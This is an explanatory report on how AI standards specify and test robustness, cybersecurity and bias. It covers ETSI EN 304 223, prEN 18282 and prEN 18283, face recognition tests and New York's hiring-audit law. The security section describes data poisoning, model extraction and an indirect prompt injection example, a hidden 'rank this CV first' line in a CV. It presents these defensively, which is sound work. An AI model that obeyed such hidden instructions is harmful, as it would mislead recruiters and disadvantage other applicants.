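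Testers now try several different kinds of attack, including at least one that does not need the gradient, and record the worst result for each image. They also use adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence based on how it works. RobustBench's maintainers point out that adaptive evaluations "cannot be standardized by definition", so they restrict the kinds of model they accept and invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks. Even adaptive tests are not conclusive, since researchers have broken several defences that their own developers had already tested this way.

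This is a problem for standards bodies because the European Commission's reviewers want tests to be reproducible, but a developer can tune a model to a fixed test, and an open-ended search by experts will not give the same result twice. The sensible compromise is probably to require both a fixed test suite and an expert search, with the suite as a minimum. The Part 3 draft does not go that far. Its short passage on adversarial robustness lists attacks that an assessor "can" use, including the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which takes a single step along the gradient. The passage does not require a stronger attack, a second attack or an adaptive one, so a provider could follow it and repeat the mistake that made early defences look good.

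A model that withstands one kind of change may not withstand another. *Auto-ART* describes a study that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the researchers counted the worst result across all the attacks, accuracy was below that of random guessing. These attacks alter only the input, so they don't test for other threats such as data poisoning and prompt injection, which belong to security testing.

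### Who chooses ε and the pass mark

The small network above passes at ε = 0.1 and fails at ε = 0.3. A claim that a model is "robust" therefore means little without ε, the distance measure and the share of inputs that passed. ISO/IEC leaves these choices to the user. Its Part 3 draft requires organisations to set a threshold before the assessment and justify it in their documentation, but gives no figures. AI standards in general tend not to set minimum scores.

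However, an organisation that sets no threshold at the outset can choose one during development, after evaluating the system's baseline performance. The workflow in Part 1 also allows a team that misses its objectives to go back and change the metrics. This is normal engineering, but an outsider who sees only the final pass cannot tell how many attempts came before it.

Another weakness is that the draft's main test measures only the drop in performance. If the maximum allowed drop is 3 percentage points, a system whose accuracy falls from 95% to 90% in fog fails, while one that falls from 70% to 68% passes, even though the first is more accurate both with and without fog. The draft recommends using the results of two of its more theoretical methods only to compare models, not as an absolute assessment.

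Some of its other requirements are more useful. Organisations must test perturbations in meaningful combinations as well as individually. Once the system is in use, they must regularly collect representative data and check it against the original thresholds. That would catch a change in conditions that nobody anticipated when choosing ε.

### From small perturbations to real change

Real conditions rarely change in the way ε describes. If a camera moves enough to shift a picture of a striped shirt by one pixel, some pixels can go from black to white. The ℓ∞ distance is then close to its maximum, although the picture looks the same to a person. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes the general point that such natural variation does not fit the mathematical form of a small, bounded perturbation.

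One response is to build realistic change into the proof. A benchmark in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) joined a classifier of handwritten digits to a second network that had learned to produce slanted versions of a digit. The task was to prove that the classifier would label a whole set of these versions correctly. The method is promising, but the proof's value depends on how well the second network imitates real change, and slanted digits are much simpler than a snowy road.

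Otherwise, testers have to hope that robustness to small perturbations predicts robustness to larger and more natural ones. It often does for artificial corruptions. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) compared 6,466 network designs and found that accuracy under attack correlated fairly well with accuracy under every type of corruption except changes in contrast. Mouton and colleagues found something similar in medical images when they compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which exposes a model to adversarial examples while it learns. The adversarially trained models did better on corruption tests for four of the five datasets.

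| Dataset and training | Normal images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| PathMNIST, adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| OctMNIST, ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| OctMNIST, adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% |

These gains are large, but performance on normal images drops substantially. The images were also only 32 pixels square, and the corruptions were artificial. Mouton and colleagues did not test naturally different data, such as scans from another hospital, but suggest doing so in future work.

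A model that is more accurate on ordinary test data is usually also more accurate on data that has shifted naturally. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that this relationship is close to a straight line for several natural shifts, though not for all. Researchers therefore use a measure called effective robustness, which *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) defines as a model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy the line predicts from its ordinary accuracy. If models with 80% accuracy on ordinary data typically score 70% on the shifted data and one of them scores 73%, its effective robustness is 3 points.

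*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) used this measure to check whether models that resist artificial changes, including attacks, also resist natural ones. Its eight correlations for natural dataset shifts ranged from −0.26 to 0.61, with a median of about 0.27. It concluded that better resistance to corruptions or attacks does not generally improve effective robustness to natural shifts. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) tested 55 models and found a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness within the same architecture, though pre-training on more data improved natural robustness.

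Theoretical work suggests why the results vary. A bird classifier may learn to recognise water instead of the bird, because most waterbirds in its training data appear on water. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) analyses a simple model with a true feature, which always matches the label, and a misleading one, which usually does. When the misleading feature was easier to learn, training on perturbed data could make the classifier rely on it more. When the true feature was easier to learn, the same training could help. With only a moderate bias in the data, ℓ∞ perturbations helped in a wider range of cases. The experiments used synthetic data, so they show how the effect could arise but not how often it does in real systems.

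Most of the direct evidence on natural shifts is several years old and comes from image classifiers, so newer models may behave differently. For now, a good score under AutoAttack is evidence that a model resists small malicious changes and weaker evidence that it resists noise and blur. A provider who wants to know how well a system works with another hospital's scanner or on a winter road needs test data from that scanner or road.

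## How is the security of an AI system specified and tested?

A secure AI system keeps working properly and protects confidential information when someone tries to interfere with it. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is a finished European standard that lists what organisations should do to achieve this. JTC 21's draft on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, is meant to go further by helping providers judge whether a security measure is good enough.

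### How attacks on AI differ from ordinary hacking

AI systems run on ordinary computers, so they are vulnerable to stolen passwords and unpatched servers like any other software. The model adds further weaknesses that are often harder to fix. A weakness in ordinary software is usually a mistake in particular lines of code, which a programmer can find and correct. But a model's behaviour depends on parameters it learned from data, and often nobody can tell which of them caused a failure, so the only repair may be to train the model again.

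NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, which ETSI lists among its references, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life cycle at which they happen. NIST published an updated edition in March 2025. Software for screening job applicants could face all the main types of attack.

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. Someone might plant fake CVs in a public dataset so that the model learns to favour anyone who mentions a certain chess club. The model could still do well in an ordinary accuracy test, because few if any test CVs would mention the club.

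Evasion means fooling a trained model with an altered input, such as the adversarial examples used in robustness tests. Model extraction means copying a model, for example by submitting thousands of CVs and training a second model on the scores it returns. Privacy attacks reveal information about the training data, such as whether a particular person's CV was in it. NIST also counts model extraction as a privacy attack, and prEN 18282 puts model extraction and privacy attacks under "confidentiality attacks".

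Indirect prompt injection mainly affects systems built on language models. The attacker hides instructions in material that the system will later read. For example, a job applicant could add "rank this CV first" to a CV in white text on a white background, and the recruiter who uploads the file wouldn't see it. Programmers dealt with a similar problem in databases by sending commands and data separately. A language model receives both as one stream of text, and developers have no equally dependable way to make it follow the commands without also following instructions hidden in the data.

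### What EN 304 223 requires

ETSI adopted EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The standard builds on a British government code of practice and on a specification that ETSI published in April 2025.

Three groups have most of the duties. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy and maintain it, and data custodians control who may use the data and protect its integrity. A company can belong to more than one group. The table shows the 13 principles grouped into five life-cycle phases, with D for developers, O for operators and C for custodians. The last column counts the provisions that contain at least one "shall".

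| Phase | Principle | Mainly applies to | Provisions | With "shall" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | D, O, C | 5 | 4 |
| Design | 2. Design for security | D, O | 9 | 8 |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | D, O | 7 | 5 |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | D, O | 5 | 1 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | D, O, C | 7 | 6 |
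| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | D, O | 6 | 5 |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | D, O, C | 6 | 6 |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | D | 6 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | D, O | 6 | 2 |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users | Not stated; mostly O | 5 | 4 |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches | D, O | 4 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor behaviour | D, O | 4 | 1 |
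| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | D, O | 2 | 2 |

Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain a requirement and 23 contain only recommendations. The provisions on testing and monitoring are mostly recommendations, even though these activities are the most likely to show whether an attack works. A developer must test a release for security, but it only "should" use independent testers or check whether the model's outputs reveal its training data. An operator must keep logs but only "should" analyse them, so it could conform without doing so.

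The column on who is responsible is only a guide, so an assessor has to check each provision separately. Principle 2 mainly addresses developers and operators, but one of its provisions requires data custodians to ensure that the system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data. A provision under principle 5 even requires end-users to protect sensitive data.

### Three provisions and the evidence for them

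Provision 5.2.4-2 requires developers who use training data from public sources to document how they obtained the data, where it came from and how the model uses it. ETSI's reason is that people tend to discover poisoned data after training, if they discover it at all. ETSI also recommends recording the web address and the date and time of collection. If someone later reports that a website was serving poisoned pages in March, the developer can use these records to check whether it collected any of them. To test the documentation, an assessor could pick a few hundred items at random from the training set and ask the developer to trace each one to its source.

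Provision 5.2.1-3 requires operators to adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI, and the next provision recommends that they be able to restore a "known good state". ETSI gives examples in its implementation guide, TR 104 128 of May 2025. A company with a fraud detector would keep backups of its latest clean dataset and model, and process transactions manually until it had restored a tested version. An assessor would probably ask for the plan, the backups and the record of a rehearsal. It is hard for the company to know whether a backup is clean. If an attacker poisoned the data before the first training run, every saved version of the model could be affected. According to the guide, restoring a good state may be impossible, and the company may have to train a new model.

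Under provision 5.2.5-1, developers must ensure that every model, application and system they release has been tested as part of a security assessment. The evidence would be a dated report that identifies the version tested, the attacks tried, the results and what the developer fixed. The assessor should also check that this version is still in use, since ETSI recommends but does not require new security testing after a major update. Operators must do their own testing before deployment, with the developer's support. None of these provisions specifies which attacks to try or how many may succeed.

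### The missing assessment method

ETSI's companion document, TS 104 216, is supposed to explain how to assess a system's conformity with the provisions of EN 304 223. It was still in development around the standard's launch in January 2026, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a notice from the British technology trade association techUK. Even when it is finished, using it will be optional under the current text of EN 304 223, which lists it only as an informative reference. Two assessors could therefore ask for different evidence and reach different conclusions about the same company.

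ETSI has also published TS 104 008, a general method for automated and continuous conformity assessment. When it launched the document in January 2026, ETSI (2026) argued that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for systems that change through updates and retraining. This argument is reasonable and also applies to EN 304 223, but some of that standard's provisions are easier to automate than others. Software can check every night that logging is switched on, but it cannot easily judge the quality of a threat analysis.

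The standard also has limited legal weight. ETSI's *A world first* (2026), an article in its own magazine, presents EN 304 223 as positioned to support the AI Act's cybersecurity provisions. But the Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation for the standard, so the standard does not appear to carry a presumption of conformity. JTC 21 is preparing prEN 18282 to provide that presumption.

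### What prEN 18282 adds

The draft standard prEN 18282 covers Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which deals with the cybersecurity of high-risk systems. National standards bodies began a 12-week ballot on the draft on 7 May 2026, according to ISS (2026), the Serbian standards body. iTeh Standards gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date. DIN, the German standards body, sells the draft from €149.80, whereas EN 304 223 is free to download.

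prEN 18282 is narrower than ETSI's standard. It leaves conventional cybersecurity to other documents and concentrates on five threats: data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with the model itself or with pre-trained parts), evasion, confidentiality attacks and the exploitation of weaknesses in a model's design. For each one it sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control an attack. With data poisoning, for instance, a provider might vet its sources, look for unusual records, halt training when it finds some, remove them and retrain, and limit what the system can do in case it missed any.

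The draft's main promise is to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal, and EN 304 223 has nothing comparable. The draft also has clauses on testing resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality testing and red teaming. One clause covers assumptions about what the attacker knows, which can determine the test result. For example, a defence may stop an outsider who sees only the model's answers but fail against someone who has obtained its parameters.

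The contents list gives some reason to doubt the promise. The clause on acceptance criteria takes up less than a page, since it and the next chapter both begin on page 39. That is too short to set thresholds for every attack and every kind of high-risk system, so the clause probably describes how providers should set and justify their own, as the draft standard on robustness does. Other clauses may contain criteria for particular measures. Threats to generative AI, including language models, are covered in about a page, although indirect prompt injection is among the hardest problems on the list.

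The draft also lets a provider replace a technique that is not "reasonably attainable" with another measure, if the provider justifies the choice in its technical documentation. Some flexibility is unavoidable when the techniques are immature, but a provider could use this clause to avoid an expensive test. If the provider assesses its own system, no outsider would review the justification before the system is sold.

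### ISO/IEC 27090 and NIST's overlays

ISO/IEC 27090 will give international guidance on security threats to AI systems. In May 2026, prEN 18282 still cited it as a draft international standard and used its definitions of data poisoning and model theft. Shared definitions let a company that tests for "model theft" in two markets run one test for both. Because ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, it will contain no requirements that a company could fail to meet.

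NIST is instead developing AI overlays for SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls, which US federal agencies already use. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. In a concept paper of August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents and groups of agents, plus one for AI developers. Organisations that already use the catalogue could add AI to their existing security reviews, which should make the overlays easier to adopt than a separate standard. However, the concept paper contained no finished overlay to assess a system against.

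### Do the controls stop attacks?

The main criticism of these documents is that they check whether controls exist, not whether attacks fail. EN 304 223 requires developers who offer outside customers access to a model through an API (a connection for other software) to apply controls against attacks by that route, and suggests limiting the rate of queries. Suppose the limit is 1,000 queries a day per account and an attacker needs 100,000 to copy the model. Copying it would take 100 days with one account but only one day with 100 accounts, and the developer could still pass an audit because the limit exists.

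Only one provision in ETSI's standard concerns outcomes. Provision 5.1.2-2 requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems are designed and implemented to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". Perhaps no current system could meet this requirement if it is read literally, and a later provision acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. Operators may also consider cost and their own tolerance for risk when choosing controls. An assessor would have to decide what "withstand" means, because the standard doesn't specify an attack, an attack budget or a success rate.

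Adding a test only partly solves the problem, because vulnerable software can pass it. Suppose a tester tries 300 hidden instructions on the screening software, and each independently has a 1% chance of working. The software has about a 5% chance of resisting all 300 and passing the test (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An attacker who then makes another 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures, and researchers have repeatedly adapted their attacks to break defences that were reported as strong. A pass therefore means little unless the report states how many attempts the testers made, how skilled they were and whether they knew how the defence worked.

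Process requirements stay valid as attacks change. A test suite from 2023 would miss many of the attacks that matter now, but a company would still need an inventory of its models, a recovery plan and a way to deliver patches. Some controls also limit the damage even when the attack goes undetected. EN 304 223 requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. If software for screening job applicants can read CVs and write scores but cannot send email, a hidden instruction might produce a wrong score but could not make the software email other applicants' details to a stranger.

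The reply is a good reason to keep the process requirements, but not to leave out results. As with robustness, a standard could require an open-ended search by experts and also require the provider to disclose the effort and the success rate. ETSI already recommends independent testers, so an obvious first step would be to change that "should" to a "shall".

### Security rules for vehicles and medical devices

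Some sectors already have binding security rules that cover products containing AI, though the rules weren't written specifically for AI. One example is UN Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity, which came into force in January 2021 and which the EU has applied to all new vehicles since July 2024. A manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, showing that it has a system for managing cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life, and then needs approval for each type of vehicle. Before approval, the manufacturer must carry out "appropriate and sufficient" tests of whether its security measures are effective, and the approval authority or its technical service must test a vehicle to verify that it has the documented measures. The manufacturer must also report on its monitoring at least once a year.

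This combination of process and product checks is stronger than anything in EN 304 223, mainly because an outsider can refuse approval. But the regulation does not define how much testing is sufficient, and it mostly lists threats such as false messages, tampered updates and unauthorised access to the vehicle's electronics. A manufacturer could deal with all of those and still use a pedestrian detector that someone had poisoned during training, unless its own risk assessment covered that attack.

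In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to new applications for "cyber devices" since 29 March 2023. Cyber devices are medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The manufacturer must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for monitoring and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including a procedure for coordinated disclosure. The manufacturer must also maintain processes that provide "reasonable assurance" of security, supply patches, and list the device's software components in a software bill of materials.

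The bill of materials helps a hospital check whether a newly discovered weakness in a software library affects its scanners. It does not have to list the datasets that trained the model, so it would not help in the same way if one of them were poisoned. ETSI's implementation guide suggests an equivalent for machine learning, generated by scanning tools, as an optional safeguard. A model is also harder to patch than a library. Section 524B requires manufacturers to fix, as soon as possible, critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks. If the fix is to retrain a diagnostic model, the manufacturer also has to check that the new version detects disease as well as the old one.

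## How do standards measure bias, and who decides what is fair?

A system can be accurate overall and still make far more mistakes about some groups of people than about others. To measure bias, testers calculate results for each group and compare them. There are several reasonable criteria for a fair result, and in most real cases no system can satisfy all of them at once, so someone has to choose which to apply. Under prEN 18283, the draft European standard on managing bias, the provider chooses.

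### Four measures of fairness

Suppose software screens 1,000 job applicants from group A, 500 of them qualified, and 1,000 from group B, 200 of them qualified. It recommends 500 people from group A, 400 of them qualified, and 200 from group B, 160 of them qualified.

| Measure | What must be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants recommended | 50% | 20% |
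| Equal opportunity | Share of qualified applicants recommended (sensitivity) | 80% | 80% |
| Equal false positive rates | Share of unqualified applicants recommended | 20% | 5% |
| Predictive parity | Share of recommended applicants who are qualified (positive predictive value) | 80% | 80% |

This software satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity but fails the other two. Its recommendations are equally likely to be right for both groups, but an unqualified person from group A is four times as likely to be recommended as an unqualified person from group B.

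The provider could equalise the false positive rates by recommending another 120 unqualified people from group B. But then only 160 of that group's 320 recommended applicants would be qualified, and a recruiter who noticed would have a reason to discount applicants recommended from that group. Demographic parity would lower the qualified share further. If the software recommended 500 people from group B, at least 300 would be unqualified, because the group has only 200 qualified applicants.

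### Why the measures conflict

Let p be a group's base rate, here the share of its applicants who are qualified. Write TPR for the sensitivity, PPV for the positive predictive value and FPR for the false positive rate. In a group of N people, the software makes TPR × p × N correct recommendations, and for each of these it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong recommendations by the (1 − p) × N unqualified people gives

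FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

With PPV and TPR both at 0.8, the two groups get

Group A (p = 0.5): FPR = 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%

Group B (p = 0.2): FPR = 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%.

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR, only the first factor can differ, and it differs whenever their base rates do. The exceptions are software whose recommendations are always right or always wrong.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this equation to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a high-risk score. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Both sides' figures were correct. In the data, 51% of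 Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With those base rates, a tool with equal PPV and equal sensitivity for both groups would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

Many tools give a probability instead of a yes or no, and a similar result holds for them. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a tool can meet three fairness conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The first condition is that scores are calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people given a 30% risk turn out to be true cases. The second is that the average score for true cases is the same in both groups, and the third is that the average score for non-cases is the same in both groups. A tool that nearly meets all three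 conditions must be close to one of the two exceptions, so asking only for approximate fairness doesn't help much. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so a human recruiter or judge faces the same conflict.

This matters less when the base rates are closer. If 48% of group B were qualified instead of 20%, its false positive rate would be 18.5%, and a tolerance of two percentage points would cover the difference from group A's rate.

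The base rate can also be wrong. "Reoffended" usually means the police made another arrest, and "qualified" may mean that a past employer hired similar people. If police or employers treated one group unfairly, three of the four measures build that unfairness into the test, because they are calculated as if the recorded outcomes were correct. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it doesn't use those outcomes, but for the same reason it cannot distinguish bias in the tool from a real difference in qualifications.

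### What the documents require

Five documents on bias come up most often, and they differ a good deal in how much they ask for.

| Document | Status | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24027:2021 | Technical report | Overview of bias, fairness and the sources of bias |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791:2024 | Technical specification | Steps for treating bias in classification and regression |
| IEEE 7003-2024 | Voluntary standard | A process for addressing bias when creating algorithms |
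| ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024 | International standard | How to estimate and report differences between groups in biometric systems |
| prEN 18283 | Draft European standard | Requirements for assessing and treating bias under the AI Act |

ISO's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (TR 24027, 2021) is mainly useful as a checklist of what can go wrong. It covers biased data and biased people, including automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. As a technical report, it sets no requirements.

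TS 12791 is more practical. Its contents list (ISO, 2024) covers the life cycle from the start of a project, with clauses on identifying the people affected, choosing data sources and setting acceptance criteria. CEN and CENELEC have adopted it, but *Standardised bias?* points out that it is still a technical specification, not a standard. A provider that follows it gets no presumption of conformity.

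The draft standard prEN 18283 should fill that gap. According to StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, its scope includes bias in the data used to build or assess a system and bias that results from the algorithm's design. The public enquiry opened in October 2026, so the text may still change.

### The bias profile in prEN 18283

According to *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026), the draft acknowledges that a provider cannot optimise every bias metric at once. It requires the provider to identify the groups at risk, starting from the grounds of discrimination in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability and age. For each risk, the provider chooses a metric, justifies it, and fixes the tolerance before testing. The provider records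 all of this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the technical documentation.

For the screening software, a provider might decide that the main harm is overlooking qualified people. It would then choose equal opportunity as its measure and perhaps allow the groups' sensitivities to differ by up to 5 percentage points. Setting the tolerance first prevents the provider from measuring a 9-point gap and then deciding that 10 points is acceptable. The draft standard on robustness is weaker on this point because it allows a threshold to be chosen after baseline results.

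The draft also puts the burden of proof on the provider, who, as Napolitano describes it, must show by testing that the system is acceptable. This can matter a lot when the test is small. In the example above, both sensitivities were 80%, but they came from only 500 and 200 qualified people, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6.6 to +6.6 points. If the whole interval had to lie within the 5-point tolerance, the software would fail until the provider had tested more than 1,700 people from each group. Under the opposite rule, where software passes unless the test finds a significant difference, a provider would do best to test as few people as possible.

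Testing is mandatory for the data and the system's outputs but only recommended for real-world outcomes. This is a serious omission for tools that advise people. If recruiters tend to ignore the software's recommendations for group B, its outputs could stay within every tolerance while few people from that group get interviews.

### Face recognition: the best-measured case

Few other kinds of AI have been tested for demographic differences on the scale of NIST's face recognition tests. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. A false negative occurs when the software fails to match two photographs of the same person, and a false positive occurs when it matches photographs of two different people. False negative rates usually varied between demographic groups by a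 factor of less than 3, while false positive rates often varied by a factor of 10 to more than 100.

With good-quality photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China reversed the pattern for East Asian faces, which suggests training data is at least part of the cause. Women had more false positives than men, but the gap was smaller than the one between regions.

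Some newer results still show large gaps between demographic groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives figures for one algorithm at a single threshold. The algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, but about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. The photographs were good portraits, so poor lighting does not explain the difference.

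Even a tiny error rate can matter when software compares one face with everyone in a database. NIST gives the example of a database with 20,000 women and 80,000 men, where the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 for women and 1 in 10 million for men. A search for a woman who is not in the database would return a wrong person about 18% of the time. A search for a man who is not in it would do so 0.8% of the time, even though the database has four times as many men.

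ISO/IEC 19795-10 sets out how to report such differences. According to its abstract, it covers both recognition errors and failures to enrol a person in the system (ISO, 2024). According to NIST, the standard mandates two summary measures. One is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The other divides the highest error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. If four groups have 1, 1, 1 and 16 false matches per million comparisons, the geometric mean is 2 and the result is 8. An algorithm with ten times as many errors in every group would also get 8, so the summary is of little use without the underlying rates. ISO (2024) already lists the standard as due for revision.

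NIST's *FRTE Demographics* publishes each algorithm's lowest and highest false match rates among 50 groups, defined by region of birth, age and sex, so buyers can compare products. Some developers have reduced the differences between groups since 2019. Grother (2026) reported in a June talk, *Face Recognition*, that the leading algorithms succeed in every search under good conditions, but still listed demographics among the caveats.

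Publishing a measurement of bias does not oblige anyone to act on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition errors as of March 2026. It also describes Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used the technology to look for shoplifters. Federal regulators banned the company from using it in stores for five years, noting more false positives in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities.

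### New York's compulsory bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforceable since July 2023, specifies the bias metric. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not, for example, age or disability.

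The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb used by US federal agencies, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The screening software in the earlier example has a ratio of only 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, even though it satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and still comply with the law.

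Few employers have published audit reports or candidate notices. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500 (the largest US companies).

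The missing audits do not prove that employers broke the law, because the law applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software, and only the one that gave its score the most weight would need an audit. Outsiders cannot see how much weight an employer gives the score, so they cannot tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law or exempt from it, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

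In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city's agency had found one.

The published results are hard to interpret, and employers and critics could quote different figures to support opposing views. In the reports Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8, but Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Both figures can be true because a typical report contains dozens of ratios, for each sex, each racial group and their combinations.

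Some audits also had little connection to real hiring. The law lets auditors use test data when there is too little historical data, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants.

The metric itself is also flawed because it can miss unequal access to interviews. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply, and 250 from each score above the median, which gives a perfect ratio of 1. If the top 100 scores all belong to group A and the employer interviews only those 100 people, nobody from group B gets an interview. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who worked for Holistic AI, a company that sells such audits, concluded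 in *Local Law 144* that this metric cannot reliably detect bias. The argument holds regardless of their commercial interest.

### Should the provider choose?

Napolitano objects that under prEN 18283 the company being judged still decides what counts as fair. Only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile, so people affected by a system have no right to know in advance which metric the provider chose or how large a difference it accepts. For most high-risk uses, the provider also assesses its own system.

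Her main example is Facebook's delivery of job advertisements. An investigation in France found that women made up 93% of the people shown an advertisement for preschool teachers but 6% of those shown one for mechanics, although the advertisers had not targeted either sex. Meta, Facebook's owner, told the French equality regulator that its algorithms are designed to reach the people most interested. The regulator found the practice discriminatory, as a Dutch human rights body had earlier in 2025. In its defence, Meta had in effect chosen a fairness measure that favoured it. Under equal opportunity, Meta would have had to show that women and men who wanted to be mechanics saw the advertisement equally often.

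No single metric suits every use. Chouldechova considers demographic parity a reasonable goal in hiring, where the law may require it, but hard to justify for predicting crime. Even one technology may need different metrics. When face recognition unlocks a phone, a false negative is a nuisance to the owner, while at a football stadium a false positive could get a bystander detained. In some police searches, the software always returns a fixed number of candidates for an officer to review. Every search for someone outside the database then produces false positives, so comparing false positive rates between groups would be uninformative. New York City imposed one metric on all scoring tools, and it fits badly wherever employers pick only the top few applicants.

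This is a good argument against using one metric for all AI, but it does not justify letting each provider choose its own. A committee writing a standard for hiring software could set the metric for that use, with employers, trade unions and civil rights groups taking part. Until one does, the most useful change would be for providers to publish the bias profile. A provider that had to defend its tolerance in public would find it harder to choose a generous one. Publication would not be enough, as New York shows, because companies that decide for themselves whether a rule applies to them can avoid publishing anything.

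### Testing for bias requires sensitive data

A tester needs to know or estimate each person's ethnic group to compare error rates between groups, so deleting this information from the test data makes bias very hard to detect. A system trained without it can still be unfair, because a postcode or first name can reveal much of the same information.

In New York, 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.9, and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 45/150, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that disclosed how much data was missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. Under the milder assumption that the missing applicants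 resembled the others, the share was 28%. Proxies can help. NIST uses country of birth in place of ethnicity, but it has to leave out countries such as France and the United States, where recent migration makes the proxy unreliable.

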